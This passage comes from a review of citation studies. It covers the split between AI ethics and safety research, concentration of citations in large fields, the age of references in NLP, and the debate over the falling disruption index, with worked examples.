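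The best evidence of this separation comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which covers 1,775 ethics papers, all from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read the full texts and found no reference to the other field in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

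References to the other field were mostly brief. The model also scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and 95.4% of all papers scored low on both. To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. Their first scores agreed only moderately with the model's (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination). Agreement rose after they considered the model's reasons and revisited some of their scores.

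These percentages have no baseline. A paper on making a robot explore safely has little reason to cite one on biased hiring software, and most papers in any two neighbouring fields probably don't cite each other. Social scientists, for instance, cited AI research less than expected given its growth. A lack of citations matters more where the fields share a problem, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several such problems, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to teach a system human values.

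The two fields overlap most often on human values. About a quarter of the 59 papers that really combined them worked on learning human preferences, compared with a tenth of the papers that did not engage with the other field. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attacks, which was a topic in a fifth of the latter group.

Some references between the fields are hostile. Of the ethics papers that referred to safety, 5.5% rejected its approach outright, for example by arguing that fear of future catastrophes draws attention away from present harm. Only 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics rejected the ethics approach outright. A citation graph would show even hostile references as links between the fields, just as it puts Dreyfus among the symbolic researchers he criticized.

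Silva found an idea that should have spread between the two communities but apparently did not. Several papers show that filters for toxic language, which are themselves a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, but they present this as an ethics problem. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva's rules assign most work on social bias to ethics, which partly explains why no safety abstract named Black communities. The rules do not explain the count of three, because the model recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class.

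Training and habits may explain some of the distance. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and placed less value on studies with human participants. The team recruited mainly at a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so those who never attend such meetings probably collaborate even less.

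### Fairness research by country

Ethics research has its own divisions. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all published since 2015. Yearly output rose from 53 papers in 2021 to 156 in 2025. Of the papers analysed, 48.7% had first authors in the United States, and the Gini coefficient for first-authored papers across 52 countries was 0.78. American dominance was greatest in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and tests that researchers use in areas such as medicine and language.

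Half of the papers had nine citations or fewer, while the mean was 93.5. The three most cited papers had 14,541 citations between them, more than a fifth of the total.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared 11 countries by their number of papers and the median citations per paper. The rank correlation was 0.073, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order and −1 means they are in opposite orders. The United States had the most papers, 389, but its median of 13 citations was below Canada's 21 and Austria's 19. The team concluded that volume and impact are unrelated at the country level. But with only 11 countries, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the data can't rule out a moderate link in either direction. Citations also depend on subject. China had one of the lowest medians, but many of its papers were on language models and recommender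 systems, which receive fewer citations than general fairness research.

The 692 papers are also a small and uneven sample. Silva found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination at just ten conferences. Shrestha and colleagues searched mostly English-language databases and then followed citations from the papers they found, which favours well-cited work. They acknowledged that poor coverage may partly explain the apparent absence of African, Latin American and South Asian researchers, but thought better coverage was unlikely to reverse the imbalance.

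## From 2021: whether large fields keep citing the same papers

Even in a field as small as fairness research, a few papers receive a large share of the citations. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, asked whether attention becomes more concentrated as fields grow. They analysed 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in Web of Science from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest subjects.

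Chu and Evans argued that more papers bring fewer new ideas and slower change, partly because readers and reviewers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. An unfamiliar idea is then harder to publish, so researchers present their work as an extension of famous papers and cite those papers. Chu and Evans also argued that new ideas interfere with one another, like slides on a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one of them can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

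They drew six predictions from this argument. Two concern disruption, meaning whether new papers displace the work they build on. The other four concern which papers get the citations.

### What happens as a field grows

In the largest fields, the Gini coefficient of citations was about 0.5. Electrical and electronic engineering shows how the shares changed as one field grew:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom 50% |
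|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

A paper in the top 0.1% received 15 times the average number of citations at the smallest field size in the table and 57 times the average at the largest.

The last column suggests that the calculation leaves out papers nobody cited that year, because the bottom half could not have 43.7% of the citations if even an eighth of the papers had none. With those papers left out, every paper has at least one citation, so inequality stays low as long as most papers receive only one or two. Reference lists grew longer over the same decades and raised the number of citations per paper, which may explain some of the added inequality.

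Chu and Evans compared the order of the 50 most-cited papers in each subject from one year to the next. The predicted rank correlation rises from 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. Part of this rise would happen even if researchers' habits stayed the same. In a small field, a leading paper might receive nine citations a year, and chance alone would change that number by about three, enough to reorder the list. In a large field, a paper's count of 400 citations would change by about 20, or 5%.

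In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer each year, a rate that halves their annual citations in less than four years. For papers outside the top 5%, the yearly drop was closer to a quarter.

A new paper is less likely ever to reach the top 0.1% if many others appear in its field that year. In large fields, the few that reach it do so quickly. A regression on papers from 1980 predicts a median climb of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. Preferential attachment, in which a paper's existing citations bring it new ones, fits the slow climb but not the fast one, because hardly anyone can find a paper through other papers' reference lists in its first months. The fast climb is more like the first pulse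 of citations that Price hypothesized but left out of his equations.

### Old fields and large fields

Fields usually grow as they age, so it is easy to mistake the effects of age for the effects of size. A young field may try many approaches until its researchers settle on a productive set of papers, which then attracts more people. In that case the established papers would have caused the growth. Chu and Evans acknowledged in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they could not rule this out directly, but they doubted that any early set of papers could guide a field well for many decades.

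They tried to separate the two effects with a regression that included the calendar year and allowed for fixed differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. The simple comparison had given a rise of 0.49 for a hundredfold increase, or about 0.25 per tenfold increase. After the adjustment, size still had an effect, but it was less than half as large.

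Chu and Evans also checked whether the change came from new generations of researchers. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-0.1% paper when the field was ten times larger. The field's current size had at least 16 times the effect of its size when the author started out, so experienced researchers changed their habits too.

A field can advance even if its list of top papers stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. Like Lowry's paper, it describes a way to measure protein. Chu and Evans agreed that few people would call molecular biology stagnant.

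### The list that deep learning rewrote

Chu and Evans's data end in 2014, when deep learning had barely begun to change what AI researchers cited, so their results for AI mostly describe an earlier field. In 2025 the news team of the journal *Nature* ranked the most-cited papers of the century. The top paper, from 2016, introduced ResNet, a design that made it possible to train very deep neural networks. According to Slashdot's summary, *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*, the ResNet paper had between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, and four of the top ten papers were about AI. According to the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists*, the 2017 transformer paper ranked seventh, AlexNet eighth and a 2015 review of deep learning sixteenth. The journalist Victoria Bela reported that the ResNet paper could become the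 most-cited paper of all time within five years.

Six of the eight most-cited papers of the past two years are about language models or models that combine language with images, according to ResearchBoard's *Most-cited papers*, a ranking based on OpenAlex. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason, ranks first with 19,574 citations.

This turnover contradicts Chu and Evans's prediction that the list of top papers freezes in large fields, although they did predict how fast these papers rose. According to a blog post about their paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), new tools may be an exception to their theory because they can spread quickly even in large fields if a single researcher or small laboratory can easily check that they work. Deep learning is one of the post's two examples. A researcher can download a network and find out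 within days whether it beats the old method on a benchmark, but can't test a new theory this way.

These rankings are weak evidence of what AI researchers cite, since they include citations from every field. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, told *Nature* that AI papers have an advantage in citation counts because so many fields draw on them. ResNet and the transformer paper are about ten years old and still near the top. AI researchers may have replaced their standard references once, in the 2010s, and kept the new ones.

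### How old are AI's references?

AI researchers' references have become more recent, whereas they would get older each year if researchers kept citing the same papers. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. About 62% of the papers' references were to work from the previous five years. The share of references at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

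Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared NLP with other subjects on arXiv. They collected about 300,000 papers from 15 categories, took their references from Semantic Scholar and calculated the average age of the cited works.

| arXiv category | Mean age of references in 2013 | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
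| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Analysis of differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Nguyen and Eger concluded that citing mostly recent work is normal in fast-moving fields, where new results soon make old ones obsolete. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues disagreed in *Citation Amnesia* (2024). Using samples from OpenAlex for 1980–2023, they found that many fields began to cite old work less between 2015 and 2020, though NLP's decline of 12.8% from its peak was far larger than the 2.2% average for 20 fields. Over the whole period, the mean age of references was lowest in NLP, at 9.44 years, compared with 9.63 in machine learning and 14.90 in history. But medicine, a much older field, was close to NLP at 9.47.

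Wahle and colleagues tried to remove the effect of growth by dividing the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, which reduced the decline in NLP only to 10.4%. This is a poor test because references get younger when a literature grows faster, not when it is larger.

Comparing the ages of real references with those of randomly chosen ones, as in Price's immediacy effect, gives different answers depending on the growth rate used. Under steady growth, randomly chosen references have a mean age of 1.44 times the doubling time. NLP papers on arXiv increased 32-fold between 2013 and 2022, doubling every 1.8 years, so random references would have a mean age of 2.6 years. The actual mean in NLP is 6.2 years, so by this measure researchers cite a lot of old work. But at the AI Index's doubling time of 8.2 years, random references would have a mean age of 11.8 years, and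 the same researchers would seem to favor recent work.

Differences in reference age between neighbouring topics are harder to explain by growth. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and evaluation metrics are formulas or programs that score the quality of generated text, so the two do nearly the same job. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) analyses papers from 2025 and reports a mean reference age of 3.6 years for work on reward models and 5.0 years for work on metrics. In the reward model papers, 62.2% of references were less than two years old. Some reward model researchers may be solving problems that the metrics community worked on years ago.

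Wahle and colleagues also tested whether the same NLP papers stay popular by comparing their citation rankings in consecutive periods. For papers from the 1980s, the correlation between the rankings for the 1990s and the 2000s was −0.04, so popularity in one decade was almost unrelated to popularity in the next. The highest correlation in the study was 0.46, between 2010–2015 and 2015–2020. The rise could mean that the standard references have become more stable, or only that rankings change less over five years than over ten. None of these figures is comparable with Chu and Evans's 0.74, which covers 50 papers over a single year. Wahle and colleagues did notice that the top papers changed rank less.

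### Citing one's own field

Researchers can also narrow their reading by citing mostly their own field. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million references from about 77,000 NLP papers. The share that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. The share that went to computer science as a whole, which includes NLP, rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Among references outside computer science, linguistics' share fell from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020.

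The team scored the range of fields by subtracting the Herfindahl index of the fields' shares from 1, so a score of 0 means all references go to one field. The score for references made by NLP papers fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for 23 fields rose by 0.08. Highly cited NLP papers used to draw on more fields than others did, but in the 2010s they drew on fewer.

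Much of the increase in NLP's self-citation was bound to happen, because there was little NLP research to cite in 1980. By 2022, the share of NLP's references that went to other NLP papers had only reached the average for all fields. The shift away from linguistics is a bigger change and probably has more to do with methods, since deep learning relies more on mathematics and computing than on grammar.

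Li and colleagues found the opposite trend in their 13 conferences, with AI subfields relying less on their own literature and more on outside disciplines. The two results may be compatible, because an NLP paper that cites a machine learning paper is citing work outside its subfield but still within computer science.

Industry funding may make AI papers' citations more inward-looking. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded papers at ten AI conferences. Among papers from 2018–2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work and favoured one another, but by about 2%, which is too little to explain much of the concentration in AI.

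### Can the leaders change while the inequality stays?

Chu and Evans treated the concentration of citations and an unchanging list of most-cited papers as parts of one process, but citations can be concentrated even when the most-cited papers keep changing. If a different paper took 60 of every 100 citations each year, the Gini coefficient would stay high.

The simulation in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) produced a milder version of this. Eight language models chose references over 11 rounds from a catalogue that gained 120 papers each round. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.37–0.48 in the first round to 0.54–0.64 in the last, depending on the model, and the top 1% of papers increased their share of citations from about 4% to 5–6%. Yet by the measure used, roughly 75–85% of the papers in the top tenth had not been there the round before. Much of that turnover was automatic because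 the catalogue was growing fast. The AI literature is also growing fast, so new papers at the top are not evidence that attention has spread more evenly.

The average age of references can also fall while citations become more concentrated, if AI researchers drop old papers and all cite the same few new ones.

### Does knowledge grow in a straight line?

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure how much knowledge the growing citation network contains. They used 213 million publications from the Microsoft Academic Graph and 7.6 million US patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the study's index of knowledge grew almost linearly, both overall and within individual disciplines.

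The index is the difference between two entropies, measured in bits. Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty about where citations fall if one ignores the lines of descent between papers, and structural entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once one accounts for them. Kang and colleagues call the difference knowledge, meaning the uncertainty that the network's structure removes.

To calculate it, they first give each paper a weight *V*, equal to its citations plus a share of the weight of every paper that cites it. A citing paper divides its weight equally among its references. A paper *v* with *r* references then contributes

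K(v) = the sum of [V(v)/(rW)] × log₂[r V(u)/V(v)] over all papers *u* that *v* cites

where *W* is the total number of citations. The six papers A to F from the first example, with nine citations between them, give:

| Paper | Citations | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 0.53 bits |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| E and F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.27 bits. A contributes nothing because every other paper descends from it, so knowing that a citation belongs to A's family removes no uncertainty. D contributes more than C because it connects two earlier papers.

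The method treats each paper as a belief and each citation as passing a belief on. Citations made out of courtesy or to attack a paper therefore count as much as citations that acknowledge a real influence, and a correct result that nobody has cited adds nothing. Kang and colleagues point to earlier work in which the index matched the importance of classic papers and of Nobel laureates' research, but such papers also tend to have many citations.

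A bigger problem is that the formula makes a straight line likely. If every paper cited just one other, the index could never exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of papers. That limit rises by one bit each time the literature doubles, so it rises in a straight line when the literature grows exponentially. Longer reference lists raise the limit, but the logarithm still slows the index's growth, so the straight line may reflect the formula as much as the growth of knowledge.

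Kang and colleagues looked for support outside the index by examining 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960. The time from conjecture to proof showed no significant trend. The sample leaves out conjectures that are still open, and a steady waiting time doesn't show that the total amount of knowledge grows linearly.

They also found that 9.27% of publications accounted for 90.73% of the index. The line bends at certain dates, often near major discoveries. If AI followed the general pattern of gaining the same amount of knowledge each year from a growing number of papers, the average 2024 paper would have added about 40% as much as the average 2013 paper.

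### Scientists who use AI

AI also affects citations in fields that use it as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

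Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, the team turned papers into lists of numbers, as Li and colleagues did for their maps, and measured the width of the space that batches of papers covered. This space was 4.63% narrower for batches of AI papers than for other batches. The team found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful and had little relation to a topic's earlier funding or attention.

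Citations to the AI papers were more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 for the rest. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues describe this pattern as a star around one famous work, and see it as a sign that researchers are crowding onto popular problems without building on one another's results. But the papers citing an AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers. This may partly explain the lower rate of cross-citation, since geologists and cancer researchers who use the same method have little reason to cite each other.

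Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, so the narrowing they found does not show whether AI research itself has narrowed. They also could not show that AI caused the gains in citations. The advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-equipped scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI.

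## From 2023: the dispute over falling disruptiveness

The dispute is about the disruption index, or CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017 to study technological change. Chu and Evans found that the share of papers that displaced the work they built on fell from about 49% to 13% as fields grew. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this result in an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline over time. Other researchers think much of the decline comes from bad records and longer reference lists.

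### The index on six papers

If researchers who cite a new paper stop citing the papers it drew on, the new paper has presumably replaced them. If they keep citing both, it has added to them. To score a paper, one counts the later papers that cite it but none of its references (nF), those that cite it and at least one of its references (nB), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (nR). Then

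CD = (nF − nB) / (nF + nB + nR)

The index runs from −1, the most consolidating score, to 1, the most disruptive. For the papers A to F used earlier as an example, it gives:

| Paper | Refers to | nF | nB | nR | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| C | A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| D | A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| E | B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | A, B, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

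B's only reference is A. D and F cite both B and A, E cites B without A, and C cites A without B, so B's score is (1 − 2)/4. C has one citation and B has three, but C scores higher because the only paper that cites C does not cite A.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to this. They point out that a paper can score 0.33 with only three later papers in the calculation, and that nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough. They also reanalysed the data behind a 2026 *Science* article by Cui and colleagues, which reported that scientists do less disruptive work as they age. In those data, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) have the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, while China ranks 66th with 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems cite differently, perhaps replacing internationally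 known references with local ones.

### A decline in every field

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the index for 24.7 million papers in Web of Science from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They used only citations from the first five years after publication, so that old and new papers had equal time to collect them. The average fell in every field. These are the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls:

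| Field | Average at the start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

An important paper can have a low score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced earlier models, scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons, which made established theorems more useful, scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel Prizes. The number of highly disruptive papers, those scoring above 0.25, stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously, so the average fell mainly because researchers published many more papers with lower scores.

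Park and colleagues doubted that declining quality was the cause, because the index also fell for Nobel-winning papers and for papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. They also doubted that scientists had used up the easy discoveries, since different fields were unlikely to do so at similar rates. They attributed the decline to scientists using a narrower range of past knowledge. Scientists increasingly cited the same famous papers, their own papers and older papers, and all three habits were associated with lower scores. The shift toward older papers doesn't fit AI well, because the average age of AI researchers' references fell sharply after 2013.

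As evidence that does not depend on citations, Park and colleagues reported that the ratio of different words to total words in paper titles had dropped by between 76.5% and 88%. That ratio drops in any growing body of text, because a long text repeats more words than a short one, so the drop means little unless one corrects for size. The change in verbs is more interesting, with "produce" and "determine" among the most common in titles in the first decade of the data and "improve" and "enhance" in the last.

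### Records without references

Paper A scores 1 because it has no references. Later papers have no references of its to cite, so nB and nR are both zero and the index becomes nF/nF. Any paper without references scores 1 once someone cites it.

If a database loses B's reference to A, B's score jumps from −0.25 to 1, and the average of the five defined scores rises from 0.12 to 0.37. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that references had been lost in this way on a large scale. Old records are more likely to lack references, so the early averages contain more false scores of 1. If a third of one year's papers have no recorded references and the rest average zero, that year's average is 0.33, close to the 1945 figure for the physical sciences.

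A bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values from Park and colleagues' charts, so the charts left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. In SciSciNet, an open database derived from the Microsoft Academic Graph, they found that 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers scored 1 and that 97% of those had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for a random sample of entries with no recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have some.

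Park and colleagues had used a regression to control for the number of references in each paper, but they assumed a smooth effect and missed the jump at zero references. Holst's team added one yes-or-no variable for papers without references. The model then explained 95% of the variation in paper scores, up from 15%.

The patent data begin in 1976, so they also lack references to older patents, which makes the earliest patents in the set look more disruptive than they were. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, Macher and colleagues restored the missing references in 2024 and found that the decline shrank but did not disappear.

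### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) responded in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* by applying the Holst team's regression, including the variable for papers without references, to their Web of Science data. The predicted disruptiveness score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). For patents it fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

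They also criticized the SciSciNet data. By matching records to another database, they found that the Holst sample contained at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, along with 1.5 million books and proceedings. These included 456 *For Dummies* guides and two dozen children's books about Curious George. Such works legitimately have no references. They made up 40% of the matched sample in 1945 and 8% in 2010, so their shrinking share could explain why entries without references became rarer. Some breakthrough papers also cite nothing, including Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography.

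Of the papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. Web of Science is therefore the better source for papers that SciSciNet got wrong, but the sample was drawn from SciSciNet's errors, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors Web of Science has of its own. In a wider comparison, references were missing only from Web of Science in 1.2% of cases and only from SciSciNet in 19.1%. If 1.2% of records had a false score of 1, the average would rise by about 0.01, or by more in the early decades if the errors are concentrated there.

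The reply makes it hard to argue that bad records explain the whole decline, but the remaining decline is much smaller than the one that made headlines. The fall of 0.082 is between a sixth and a quarter of the falls of 0.36 to 0.48 in the 2023 paper, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the regression also adjusts for other changes in how researchers publish and cite. Park and colleagues preferred to express the decline in ranks, with the average paper dropping 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Most scores are very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past many others.

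The critique appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under a softer title. According to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB, 2026), where Holst works, it is now called "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". *Nature* published *Reply to: Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption* (2026) on 12 August. VUB's summary still said that almost the entire reported decline disappears after correction, which is a stronger claim than the one in the new title.

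### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) argues that disruption scores from different decades would not be comparable even with perfect records. Citation inflation is the growth in the total number of citations that researchers make each year. The number of papers in Web of Science grew by about 3.3% a year and the length of the average reference list by 1.8%, so total citations grew by 5.1% a year and doubled every 13.6 years.

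Suppose C also cites a popular older paper, G, and twenty later papers cite G but not C. The value of nR for C rises from 2 to 22, and C's score drops from 0.33 to 1/23, or 0.04. If B cites G instead, B's score goes from −0.25 to −1/24, or −0.04. Either way, the score moves close to zero even though the citations to B and C have not changed.

Petersen and colleagues rearranged the formula to show why this happens in general:

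CD = [(nF − nB)/(nF + nB)] / [1 + nR/(nF + nB)]

The part in the first brackets depends only on the papers that cite the focal paper and lies between −1 and 1. The ratio nR/(nF + nB) has no upper limit and grows with the length of the reference list. If each of a paper's references attracts about as many new citations as the paper does, the ratio is roughly equal to the number of references, *r*, and the index is roughly the first part divided by 1 + *r*. In the Microsoft Academic Graph, the average list grew from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. By this rough rule, this growth alone would cut a positive score by 58%. Park and colleagues had reported falls of 92% to 100%, so longer lists could account for much of the decline but not all.

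Longer reference lists also affect the first part of the formula. Suppose E's longer list also includes A. E now cites B, C and the reference they share, so B's score drops from −0.25 to −0.75 and C's from 0.33 to −0.33. Petersen and colleagues found a similar effect from self-citation, because authors who cite their own last paper tend to cite the work it was based on as well.

To test the argument, they simulated the growth of citation networks with and without citation inflation. Without it, the distribution of scores stayed stable. They also ran a regression on three million real papers from 1990 to 2009, in which increasing the number of references from 5 to 50 lowered the score by about 0.06. That estimate compares papers from the same year, so it doesn't measure the effect of reference lists growing across all papers at once.

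*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) added a comparison of articles in *PNAS*. From 2011 to 2015, the journal published some articles in its usual format and others in a longer online format, PNAS Plus, with longer reference lists. The comparison supported the paper's claim that longer lists lower the index, but authors chose the longer format, and work that needs more pages may differ in other ways. The paper also analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, with controls for references and citations. Disruption scores rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, and the trend over the whole period was too small to matter.

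In 2023, Park and colleagues tried to correct for longer reference lists by subtracting a paper's number of references from nR. In the example, C now has two references, so the correction lowers nR to 20 and raises the score from 0.043 to 0.048. This is far too small a correction, because a single popular reference can add thousands of papers to nR.

The inventory by Wu and colleagues, which has Park, Leahey and Funk among its five authors, responds to some of these points. Wu and colleagues object that Petersen's period begins after the steepest part of the decline and that the sample omits papers with fewer than ten references. They also cite an analysis of 41 million papers by Li and colleagues, in which the share of papers scoring above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. This is better evidence than an average, because the sign of a score depends only on nF and nB,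 not on nR. But missing references still produce falsely positive scores, and longer reference lists still move citing papers from nF to nB, as happened when E cited A.

Counting studies does not settle the question, since most use the same few databases and versions of the same index. The 105 studies even include Holst's and Petersen's critiques. The inventory also covers declines in measures unrelated to citations, such as the similarity of car models, the sound of Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, but these provide little evidence about scientific papers.

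### What the index shows for AI

AI reference lists have grown faster than those in science generally. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and about 61 in 2022. That is a doubling roughly every 14 years, close to the 12 years that the densification found in physics would imply for AI. The average then fell to 56.4 in 2023 and 55.2 in 2024, and they do not know why.

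If three quarters of a paper's citing authors cite it without its references and one quarter cite it with them, the first part of the formula is 0.5. The rough rule then gives an index of 0.5/12, or 0.042, for a paper with 11 references and 0.5/62, or 0.008, for one with 61. The score falls by about 80% even though the citing authors treat the two papers the same way, so a falling average at NeurIPS would be almost no evidence about the ideas in the papers.

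Citing a famous paper pushes the index closer to zero. Suppose an AI paper receives 100 citations in five years and one of its references, perhaps the paper that introduced the transformer, receives 50,000 in the same period. Then nR is close to 50,000, and the index cannot be further from zero than about 0.002, even if none of the 100 citing papers cites any of the paper's references. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argued more generally, in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, that the index shows whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, so it measures relative rather than absolute innovation. Hardly any paper that cites the transformer paper will displace it.

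AI researchers also have to name the methods they beat. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which uses the index to compare universities with companies, describes disruption as "making previous state-of-the-art obsolete". But a researcher who adopts the new method often cites the old one too, as a baseline or for background, and the index then scores the new method as consolidating.

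The inventory includes several attempts to score AI, and they disagree:

- Xuli Tang, Xin Li and Ming Yi scored 646,100 AI papers in the Microsoft Academic Graph. The average paper's percentile fell steadily from 1950 to 2014 and then rose until the data ended in 2019.
- Van Zutphen's 2023 thesis used Web of Science for 1980 to 2020 and found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the most recent years.
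- Cao and Cai (2026) found a decline over the past two decades in nearly all kinds of AI patent.
- A 2024 study in the *Journal of Informetrics* by Tang and colleagues measured disruption from the meaning of the text, not from citations. It covered 665,000 papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023 and found a decline.

The rise after 2014 is the most surprising of these results, because longer reference lists should have pushed positive scores down. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that the general decline is not mechanical. It coincides with deep learning, which did replace older methods. The Microsoft Academic Graph stops in 2021, so no paper from 2017 or later could have five full years of citations in it. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) reports that average scores increase as citations accumulate for five of the eight versions of the index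 it compares, including the original. Cutting the window short would therefore tend to hide a rise, but if recent records lacked some of their references, that would create a false rise. Web of Science, where the decline continued, covers AI conferences poorly, so neither database is reliable on this question.

In a related result from the inventory, economics papers that used machine learning were more disruptive than other economics papers, and the gap widened after 2010. A paper that brings in a method from another field may score as more disruptive partly because its readers do not know the method's literature and so do not cite it.

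*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) calculates the disruption index for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and also has a language model judge from each title and abstract whether the paper is disruptive. The model's instructions distinguish disruption from quality, novelty and citation count, and give the transformer paper as an example of a disruptive one. But they also include the disruption index of the paper being judged, so agreement between the model and the index would not be independent support for either.

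*Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* reports that the most-cited computer science papers from 1996 to 2015 tended to have lower disruption scores. Among the most-cited third of computer science papers from 1986 to 1995, disruption scores tended to rise with citation counts.

### How much depends on the analyst

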